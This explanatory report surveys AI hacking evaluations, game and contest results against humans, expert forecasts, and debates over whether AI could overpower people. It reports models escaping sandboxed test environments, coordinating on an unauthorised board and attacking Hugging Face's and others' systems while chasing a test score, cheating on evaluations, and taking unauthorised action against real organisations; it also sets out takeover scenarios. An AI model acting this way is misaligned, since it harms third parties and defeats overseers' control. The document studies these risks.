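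AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. As of late November 2026, it does not appear to have published results from one. In July it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to treat success rates as approximate.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each would take an expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

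In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A figure of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

AISI cautions that these two models may be an isolated jump rather than the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks are too easy to show where it begins to fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do with more tokens. The direction of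 the trend is more certain than its rate, since data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, give a doubling time of 4.2 months for the related skill of software engineering.

### Attacks on real software in the laboratory

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on 226 tasks involving current software and hardware. Unlike flag challenges and ranges, these targets had no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 tasks, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found several previously unreported flaws. But it solved none of the seven hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

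OpenAI's own staff had more success. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so the staff asked Astra to adapt the attack to the current public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Experts supervised these tests for safety but gave the model no ideas. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed the company's highest risk threshold for hacking.

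The difference may come from the choice of targets and the resources available. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents and gave it the targets' source code. OpenAI describes two successes but gives no success rate across many such targets, while Irregular reports a rate for a larger and more varied set. Irregular also worked with OpenAI, so neither account is fully independent.

AI models appear to be relatively weak at avoiding detection. Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's short network-attack tasks but in only 52% of its evasion tasks, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Models could still go undetected where security tools are poor, however. When AISI had models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity.

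### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and no one had told them to attack Hugging Face.

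METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack of 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood, to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

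Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. It then moved to contain them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its access credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that its models had already been exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. The behaviour had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI (2026) argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

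Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to achieve. Hugging Face's investigation, which Fortune (2026) described in July, concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

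In the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on systems in everyday use, where nobody had prepared a route for them to find. This answers one objection to the range results, that a model might succeed only in a network built with such a route. But a single incident isn't enough to calculate a success rate, and no human team attempted the same intrusion for comparison. The agents also started inside a leading AI company, with more computing power than most criminals could afford. They were pursuing a test score, so the damage they did is a poor guide to what agents directed by a hostile group could do.

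Axios reports that OpenAI's agents accessed other companies' systems as well as Hugging Face's. AISI disclosed a separate incident in its own testing, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

A model that can find software flaws can help the software's owner repair them or help an intruder exploit them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, rewarded both finding and repairing flaws. Seven automated systems searched 54 million lines of code from widely used open-source projects, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize, as The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* reports.

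Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the number of planted flaws as 70, before a recount. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and repaired 25%. They also found 18 flaws in the final that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

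Most teams combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing, but the third-placed team, Theori, relied mostly on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. ACTION Institute, which supported one of the finalists, contrasts the cost with the weeks and thousands of dollars that manual repairs typically require. No human team worked on the same code in the contest, so this is not a direct comparison.

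Owners can search a program for flaws before they release it, which gives them a head start over intruders. But they have to deal with every serious flaw, while an intruder needs only one that works. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 11 planted flaws that they failed to repair, and an attacker with the same systems would have known about all of them.

Even a successful repair can help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was and many users are slow to install updates. ExploitBench measures this danger by giving models the repairs for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages, and asking them to attack the unrepaired versions. OpenAI reports a perfect score for Astra, although it suspects that the model had memorized some of the flaws in training. Astra still did much better than Sol on flaws disclosed after Astra's training data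 ended.

The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a contest in which ten teams of eight students and one team of up to 32 Anthropic agents defended networks against live human attackers. The agents, which had little help from Anthropic's staff, came seventh out of 11. The teams did not face equally strong opposition, because two attackers who used AI agents took on the Anthropic team while other people attacked the students. The result still suggests that current agents can defend a network about as well as a middling student team.

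Companies with the strongest models can restrict who uses them for hacking, which gives defenders some time to prepare before comparable models can be downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer planned to make downloadable by late July 2026, finished the 32-step range about three months after Mythos Preview first did.

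## How expert assessments have changed since the early 2010s

In the early 2010s, experts compared computers with people mainly by which games programs could win. By 2026, AI companies and government institutes were more concerned with whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Over the same period, researchers made forecasts with specific dates about Go, StarCraft and poker, and several can now be checked.

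### Game programs in 2014

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of advanced AI, rated computer programs at 12 games.

| Game | Bostrom's rating | His main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Superhuman | Chinook took the world title in 1994 |
| Backgammon | Superhuman | TD-Gammon reached championship level in 1992, and later programs went well beyond it |
| Othello | Superhuman | Logistello won all six games against the world champion in 1997 |
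| Chess | Superhuman | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Scrabble | Superhuman | Software had passed the best players by 2002 |
| Jeopardy! (a television quiz) | Superhuman | IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions |
| FreeCell (a solitaire card game) | Superhuman | A solver beat high-ranking players |
| Traveller TCS (a naval war game) | Superhuman with a human partner | Eurisko won the US championship in 1981 and 1982 |
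| Bridge | Equal to the best | Software reached parity by 2005 |
| Crosswords | Expert | Dr. Fill came in the top quarter of a 2012 tournament |
| Poker | Varied | Superhuman in some variants, slightly below the best at a full table of Texas hold'em |
| Go | Very strong amateur | Zen reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012 |

The evidence behind these ratings varies widely. Logistello's six straight wins are hard to attribute to luck. In 1979 the backgammon program BKG became the first program to beat a world champion at any game, but its author, Hans Berliner, later said it had been lucky with the dice. Dr. Fill's tournament result doesn't show how uneven its play was. It perfectly completed the puzzle that people found hardest but failed on a few that involved spelling words backwards or writing them diagonally.

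Two of Bostrom's ratings now look generous. His claim that bridge programs matched the best players by 2005 seems unlikely to hold for the full game, because the program that beat bridge champions in 2022 played without bidding. His poker rating reflects how programs did against ordinary good play, not against a strategy built to exploit them, like Lisý and Bowling's.

Bostrom's list contains no physical contests. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI could do most things that require thinking but little of what people and animals do without thinking. Sport fits this pattern because machines began beating professional athletes about 25 years after Deep Blue.

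### The guess about Go

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan (a step in the ranking of strong players) a year. If that continued, he thought, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in 2017.

Popular opinion was further out of date than expert opinion. The blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* describes someone suggesting that websites use Go problems to tell people from machines, on the assumption that computers couldn't solve them. The post argues that programs were already excellent players.

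The trend Bostrom used came from programs that relied mostly on tree search, and progress became much faster once programs used neural networks. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on a Go server in January 2016, reportedly because it had started using neural networks. The program darkfmcts3 had also gained two or three dan in a few months. Someone who followed these programs closely could have seen the change coming shortly before AlphaGo played Lee, but would have had little chance of doing so in 2012.

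Go programs still took a long time to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* suggests that they were better than human beginners by 1987, 30 years before the match with Ke. Progress didn't slow at the human level. By October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo had won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke in May, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

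### How people beat the StarCraft programs

StarCraft was a much harder game for the programs of this period. In 2010, the organisers of the first annual competition for StarCraft programs arranged an exhibition between the top-ranked program and =DoGo=, who had competed at the 2001 World Cyber Games (EIS, *StarCraft AI Competition Results*, 2010). Even the best programs could not beat an expert, according to EIS's *Man vs Bot*. They did better at controlling a few soldiers in a fight, and one beat a keen amateur 2–1 in battles between small groups of a single unit type.

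In 2011, Oriol Vinyals, a former StarCraft professional who later led the work on AlphaStar, easily beat Skynet, the program that won that year's competition. Buro and Churchill (2012) report in *Real-Time Strategy Game Competitions* that Skynet opened well but did not adapt when Vinyals changed strategy mid-game. It made a hopeless attack on a base defended by siege tanks, and in the final battle it shot at his medics while the tanks broke through.

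Skynet won the competition again in 2012 and then lost to Bakuryu, a strong player but not one of the world's best. *2013 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition Report* (Churchill, 2013) describes how Bakuryu noticed that Skynet's soldiers chased any of his small, fast units that came near. He ran these units around Skynet's base to keep its army busy until he had built flying units to attack with. He also arranged his buildings into a maze, so that most of Skynet's soldiers died before they reached three defensive structures that they would normally have destroyed.

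Skynet chased the small units because that was usually sensible. To avoid the trap, it would have had to connect the chase with an attack that might come five minutes later. *StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, compared seven programs of the time and found that most could not do this because their developers had scripted the overall strategy in advance. The programs reacted to events mainly at the level of individual units.

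From 2012 the competition allowed programs to save information between games. Skynet used this to learn which of its strategies worked against each opponent, and its win rate in 2013 rose by about 10 percentage points over 30 to 40 rounds. But Skynet needed many games to choose among strategies that its developer had already written, whereas Bakuryu found his counter-strategy while playing.

Churchill thought that a program could beat amateurs in single games by surprising them with an early rush, but that people would work out its strategy over a best-of-seven match. The ring attack on KataGo later showed that people could also exploit a program that had learned by self-play and was far stronger than Skynet.

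### Forecasts and outcomes

David Churchill helped run StarCraft AI competitions and was the main programmer of UAlbertaBot, one of the strongest entrants. He told The Gateway (2011), a student newspaper, that computers would probably need 10 years or more to beat people at the highest level of the game. In his 2013 report, he expected it to be at least 5 to 10 years before a program could win a best-of-seven match against the best players.

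Formal surveys collected forecasts from more people. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a series of milestones, some of them contests (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) later compared these forecasts, and those from a second survey in 2019, with what had happened by January 2022. For the surveys, the table gives the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success.

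| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the Go world champion (Bostrom, 2014) | About 2024 | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and Ke in 2017 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players (The Gateway, 2011) | 2021 or later | AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II by January 2019, but not the world's best |
| Win a best-of-seven StarCraft match against the best (Churchill, 2013) | 2018–2023 at the earliest | No such match appears to have taken place |
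| Win at poker (2016 survey) | Mid-2021 | Pluribus, July 2019 |
| Win at Atari video games (2016 survey) | Late 2033 | Agent57, March 2020 |

Researchers' forecasts were about two years too late for poker and more than 13 years too late for Atari. But looking only at milestones that AI has reached biases the sample towards late forecasts, because milestones that researchers expected too early may not have been reached yet. A fairer test is to compare how many milestones the forecasts implied by a certain date with how many AI reached. By that measure, the 2016 respondents were slightly too optimistic. Their answers implied that AI would reach 3.92 milestones by January 2022, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7, and it reached two. The 2019 respondents' answers implied 1.65, and AI reached one. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the surveys don't show that researchers consistently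 expected progress to be faster or slower than it was.

Some of the researchers' forecasts were too early, including the one for Angry Birds, a mobile game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The 2016 respondents thought a program would probably beat the best players on unfamiliar levels within a few years, but none had done so by January 2022.

The surveys' broader forecasts are less useful. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, and the same chance of automating every job within 120. A machine that was better at every task could do every job, so much of that 75-year gap probably comes from how the questions were phrased. Respondents to the polls in Bostrom's book gave a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2022. That didn't happen, but one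 outcome isn't enough to judge a 10% forecast.

### What the wording required

Whether AI reached a milestone often depends on details of the question. In the 2016 survey, winning at poker meant playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Pluribus beat players of that standard over thousands of separate hands, but it never entered a tournament, where players are eliminated one by one and have different numbers of chips. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts the milestone as met, which is reasonable but requires assuming that Pluribus's skill would carry over to a tournament.

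The survey's Atari milestone was a program that could beat professional game testers at every game without game-specific knowledge. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. This benchmark is a tester's score, which is much lower than the world record in many games, so Agent57 met the milestone without being better than the best human players.

The survey's Go and StarCraft milestones are harder to meet. AlphaGo had beaten Lee before the survey, so the researchers asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. A professional might play tens of thousands of games in a lifetime, while AlphaGo and its successors played millions. For StarCraft II, the program had to win at least half its games against the best players using only video of the screen. AlphaStar received information about units directly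 from the game, even in the version that had to move a camera.

Machines have been able to beat champions at Go since 2016. They still appear not to meet the survey's standard, which tests how quickly a program learns as well as how well it ends up playing. Someone predicting whether a Go program would win a match tomorrow can ignore how much it practised, but practice matters more for predicting how AI would do in a new kind of conflict, where nobody can play millions of games in advance.

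### From matches to thresholds

The StarCraft competitions also changed how researchers measured progress. In 2010 the organiser, Ben Weber, ran a knockout tournament of about 60 games, starting each one by hand on two laptops. Some people complained that the results depended too much on which programs happened to play each other. Churchill recalls in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* that he and a student then wrote software to run games automatically. In the 2011 competition, every program played every other one 30 times, for a total of 2,340 games. The 2012 competition had 8,279 games. Other organisers set up ladders on which programs could play all year.

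Playing more games removed most of the luck from the rankings, but they still didn't measure strength against people. Skynet finished first in 2011 and 2012 and lost to a human both times. The rankings also depended on which programs entered. In 2011 Skynet won 26 of 30 games against UAlbertaBot, UAlbertaBot won 29 of 30 against Aiur, and Aiur won 19 of 30 against Skynet. If a few more programs like Aiur had entered, Skynet might not have finished first.

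Later ladders that included people, such as those used for AlphaStar and the Generals.io agent, partly solved this problem. For general-purpose models, developers increasingly used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with no opponent. Benchmarks are good for measuring trends because they are easy to repeat with each new model. They stop being useful once models solve nearly all of the tasks, as has started to happen with the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks.

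A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what people could do with it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, therefore sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

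OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. Axios reported that OpenAI limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

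Under OpenAI's policy, a model that might be dangerous can get stricter safeguards before anyone has shown that it is, whereas a program has to beat the world champion to take the title. This is sensible when a mistake could cause serious harm, but it makes these thresholds a poor measure of the speed of progress. The seven months between High and Critical partly reflect when OpenAI ran its tests and how cautious it was.

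The thresholds also don't require a model to be better than people. A model that hacks less well than the best experts could still be rated High, because an attacker can run thousands of copies of it. Nor does outperforming people necessarily make a system dangerous, since Stockfish is far better than any human at chess and poses no danger.

The main weakness of the thresholds is that OpenAI decides when its own model has crossed one, whereas anyone can check the score of a match. Terms such as "well-protected" leave room for judgement, and Irregular's tests of Astra gave less alarming results than OpenAI's own.

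### Does a task stop counting once a machine can do it?

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". He was partly right. In the late 1950s, several experts thought a successful chess machine would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", but few people would describe the chess engine Stockfish that way. Bostrom observes that software for proving theorems and solving equations is now so well established that people hardly regard it as AI.

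People had good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. They had expected a strong chess program to need abstract concepts, flexible planning and perhaps an understanding of its opponent, all of which would be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue showed that special-purpose search on fast hardware was enough, and as Bostrom points out, the resulting program could do nothing but play chess. Its victory was evidence that chess required less general intelligence than people had thought.

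Language models also support the conclusion that excellence at chess and general capability don't require each other. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can find unknown flaws in real software but is weaker at chess than even a modest chess engine.

McCarthy's complaint is fairer when critics add a condition only after a machine has won. The StarCraft case fits this description less than it seems to. Many viewers objected to AlphaStar's speed in 2019, but DeepMind had already released a platform that limited how fast StarCraft II programs could act, to make games against people fairer, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*. The survey's condition on training for Go came after AlphaGo's victory, but the survey stated it before anyone had tried to meet it, and it measures something that the match with Lee did not.

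Dismissing a result as narrow can still be a mistake if the method behind it is general. AlphaGo could only play Go, but DeepMind soon extended its approach to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. Someone who asked only whether Go required real intelligence would have overlooked that the method could work for other games.

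## What carries over from contests to open conflict

A contest fixes the rules, the starting position and when play ends, whereas in open conflict each side tries to set these in its own favour. Some writers nevertheless expect advanced AI to beat people in a struggle for control much as Stockfish beats them at chess. Others think chess is one of the few activities in which a machine could ever win so heavily.

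### The cases side by side

In the table, an "exact" simulator is software that reproduces the contest completely, so a system can practise in it. A counter-strategy is a method people can repeat, as opposed to a single lucky win.

| Contest | Human opponents | Kind of system | Simulator | Hidden information | Limits on the machine | Trials and result | Counter-strategy for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
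| Chess at knight odds (Leela) | Grandmasters | Narrow | Exact | No | Starts without a knight | 53.5–21.5 in 75 games | Partial: playing slowly helps |
| Go (ELF OpenGo, KataGo) | Top professionals | Narrow | Exact | No | None, then two stones | 20–0 even, 1–2 with two stones | Yes: the ring attack |
| Two-player poker (Libratus) | Four specialists | Narrow | Exact | Yes | None | Ahead over 120,000 hands | None known |
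| Six-player poker (Pluribus) | 15 professionals | Narrow | Exact | Yes | None | Ahead over 20,000 hands | None known |
| Stratego (Ataraxos) | Four-time world champion | Narrow | Exact | Yes | None | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | None known |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | World champions, then the public | Narrow | Exact | Yes | 17 of 117 heroes, for both sides | 2–0, then 99% of 4,117 games | Possibly: some teams won repeatedly |
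| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | Ladder players | Narrow | Exact | Yes | Camera view, capped actions | Rated above 99.8% of players | Unclear |
| Generals.io | Best human player | Narrow | Exact | Yes | One move per turn | 189–67 | None known |
| Table tennis (Ace, 2026) | Ranked professionals | Narrow | Approximate | Little | Speed and reach near an athlete's | 17 of 24 matches | None known, little time to look |
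| Drone racing (Swift, TII Racing) | Champions | Narrow | Approximate | Little | One camera, one motion sensor | 15–10 and 4–5 | Yes: fly safely, wait for a crash |
| Simulated dogfights (Heron) | One F-16 pilot | Narrow | Exact | Only for the pilot | Forces a real F-16 can withstand | 5–0 | Not tested |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | Online league players | Narrow, with a language model | Exact for moves, none for talk | Yes | None | 40 games, twice the average score | None known |
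| Programming (OpenAI, 2026) | 12 finalists in each division | General-purpose | None, but automatic tests | No | Five minutes between submissions in one final | First in both finals | Does not apply |
| Forecasting (Metaculus, 2026) | Ten professionals | General-purpose, with extra software | None | The future | 90 minutes a question | Level over 99 questions | Does not apply |
| Persuasion (2025–26) | Champion debaters, canvassers | General-purpose | None | The listener's thoughts | Text only, for both sides | Ahead, 18,978 conversations in all | No opponent answered the AI |
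| Test-network attack (2026) | None | General-purpose | Exact | Yes | Token limit | Up to 7 of 10 attempts finished | No defenders |

Machines did best in games they could practise in an exact simulator with a clear score, and in most of those they beat the best opponents available. They won at Go in 2016, but hidden information delayed wins at poker until 2017 and at Stratego until 2025. Results were closer in table tennis and drone racing, where developers could only approximate the physical world in simulation.

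AI can do well against humans without an exact simulator, and having one isn't always enough. Programming has none, though automatic tests give a model quick feedback on its attempts. Persuasion lacks even that, because nobody can build an exact copy of a voter to practise on. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead in persuasion mainly to how much information it could supply quickly, which doesn't require such practice. Bridge's rules, by contrast, are easy to simulate, but no program has clearly beaten champions at the full game.

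The last column is the least reliable. "None known" means more for Libratus, whose opponents had a long match in which to look for a weakness, than for Ace, whose opponents had very little time. Developers also tend to arrange and publicise contests they expect to do well in, so the table probably overstates how often machines win.

### Can anyone practise for a war?

Research on human experts helps explain why simulators matter so much. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews studies of which professions develop real skill. Weather forecasters do, because they face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts often don't, because each case may be different and they may never find out whether they judged it correctly.

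The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala cites, group warfare with poker because in both, good moves reliably improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it. War is therefore learnable in principle, but an AI can't practice it millions of times, as a poker program can, except in simulation. A simulated war includes its designers' guesses about the enemy, which may be wrong. Sony's engineers found one error in their table tennis simulator only when stronger players exposed it, and a military planner might discover a comparable mistake only in battle.

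Poor feedback also holds people back. A chess champion has played thousands of serious games, while a general may have fought in one or two wars. In a real conflict, a machine would lose much of the benefit of practice, but it would face opponents less practised than Kasparov or Shin.

Sotala also considers the argument that unpredictability limits what any intelligence can achieve. If the errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. A machine could also replan every few minutes instead of looking further ahead.

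### Numbers instead of genius

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people to defeat them. He leaves aside why AI systems might attack and assumes that they have roughly human abilities and coordinate with one another. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
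2. Whoever trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky bases this estimate on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that the system arrives around 2036.
3. These copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and would outnumber the US armed forces more than a hundred to one.
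4. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run, until there were billions of them.
5. They could then secure some property and servers that people couldn't shut down, and use these as a base for building weapons or taking over other computers.

Karnofsky compares this to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks that would worry most people, even if none of the attackers were geniuses.

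The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs. If a copy needed a hundred times more than Karnofsky assumes, there would be several million copies instead of several hundred million. That would still be a very large organisation, but it would no longer be comparable in size to the human population.

The assumption that AI systems would coordinate is harder to judge. The breach at Hugging Face shows that agents can work together without permission, but they did so only for a few days and in pursuit of a test score. Karnofsky's scenario requires systems across the world, including many that people are relying on for help, to hide a shared aim until they can win. Copies of a system also share its weaknesses. A million copies of KataGo would all misjudge the same ring of stones, even though many people in a group that size would notice the danger.

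Contests provide little evidence about the fourth step, because a winning system doesn't normally carry its gains into the next match. Betting markets are an exception. The Preseen developer's AI, which started with $35, earned the sixth-best return in the history of the Kalshi market, according to Hindustan Times. FutureSearch started with $100,000 and gained about 6% between June and early September. So small sums can grow very quickly, but growth slows once a system has taken the easy profits and rivals compete for the rest. These results don't show where growth would stop in the wider economy, because it offers many more opportunities than Kalshi.

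### Losing without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related argument using chess. Someone playing the chess engine Stockfish can't predict its moves, because if he could, he would play as well as it does, but he can predict that he will lose. Yudkowsky argues that people should likewise expect to lose to an AI far more capable than they are, even if nobody can describe how it would win.

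The lack of a detailed attack plan does not prove safety, because we can predict that Stockfish will beat a human at chess without predicting its moves. But the chess prediction is reliable for reasons that may not apply to a conflict. Thousands of games have shown how strong Stockfish is, the rules are fixed, and both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish began without its queen and both rooks, a competent club player could expect to win, despite still being unable to predict its moves.

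Physical laws also limit what an AI opponent could do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Its author expects that any energy source an advanced AI built would be one people had at least considered. That would make some of the AI's options easier to foresee, but a defender still wouldn't know what it would do next.

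### How much material is skill worth?

Handicap games show that skill can make up for some material disadvantage, but how much depends on the game. Leela can beat most grandmasters at fast chess after starting without a knight. KataGo could not quite beat Shin Jin-seo at Go when it gave him two stones and he had five hours to think. In poker, a much smaller handicap, paying its opponents 0.147 big blinds before every hand, would have erased Libratus's entire winning margin.

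The rate at which skill makes up for a material disadvantage also varies within the same game. Starting without a rook hurts Leela's results far more when its opponents have 90 minutes than when they have three. In Go, KataGo lost to the ring attack even with a nine-stone head start, so extra material may be useless to a player with certain weaknesses.

Military theory offers a similar comparison. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of two forces shooting at each other. If one side has A soldiers who each put enemies out of action at rate a, and the other has B soldiers who do so at rate b, the first side wins when

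a × A² > b × B²

A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs soldiers nine times as effective to match its opponent. If the soldiers instead fight only one on one, so that the larger force can't use its extra numbers all at once, three times as effective is enough. Real battles don't follow either rule closely, but the example shows how much the value of skill can depend on the way the two sides fight.

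Nobody knows how much skill would make up for a given disadvantage in resources in a conflict between people and AI. Chess organisers can choose a handicap, play 20 games and adjust it. A conflict allows no such trials, and the two sides would have different kinds of resources. People control the power stations, factories and armies, while an AI system might have more speed and more copies.

The human advantage could also shrink before any conflict began. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI in charge of vehicles, robots and possibly weapons because doing so is profitable.

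### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can avoid this. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools.

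Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. They think people lose control only if growing capability brings AI more power and that power then escapes human direction. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think more capable AI will unavoidably gain power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power. According to a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

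They also think games give a misleading picture of what greater intelligence can do. People lose at chess because they calculate slowly, and a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. Most real work doesn't depend on fast calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system.

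*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that speed can't be the whole explanation. Its example is predicting the shape of a protein, which is not a race. Human accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good example, although the earlier scientists also used software, so AlphaFold beat people with weaker programs.

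The reply also objects to the claim that AI won't be meaningfully more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI, because this comparison counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in people. Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together played better chess than the strongest computer alone, but according to the reply, the human partner had become useless by around 2013. The objection is right about skill, but in a conflict, a person with a loyal AI is much safer than one without it, even if he contributes nothing to its decisions.

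Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also has a stated limit. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the framework as correct unless there is some future break, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems do a version of this through research that lets more copies run on the same hardware.

### The forecasting prediction

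One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two testable predictions is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that chance causes much of the error in such forecasts and that good forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

A worked example shows why chance rules out a margin like the one in chess. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be written as

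score = 2 × (1 − p)²

where p is the probability given to the outcome that happened, and lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% and averages 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. Someone who says 60% averages 0.44. Perfect knowledge of the odds improves the score by only 0.02.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the 70% is fixed, because a forecaster who understood the situation better might see that the real chance was 95%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares sports results, which involve a lot of luck, with whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might answer the second question with little uncertainty. Most geopolitical questions probably fall between the two.

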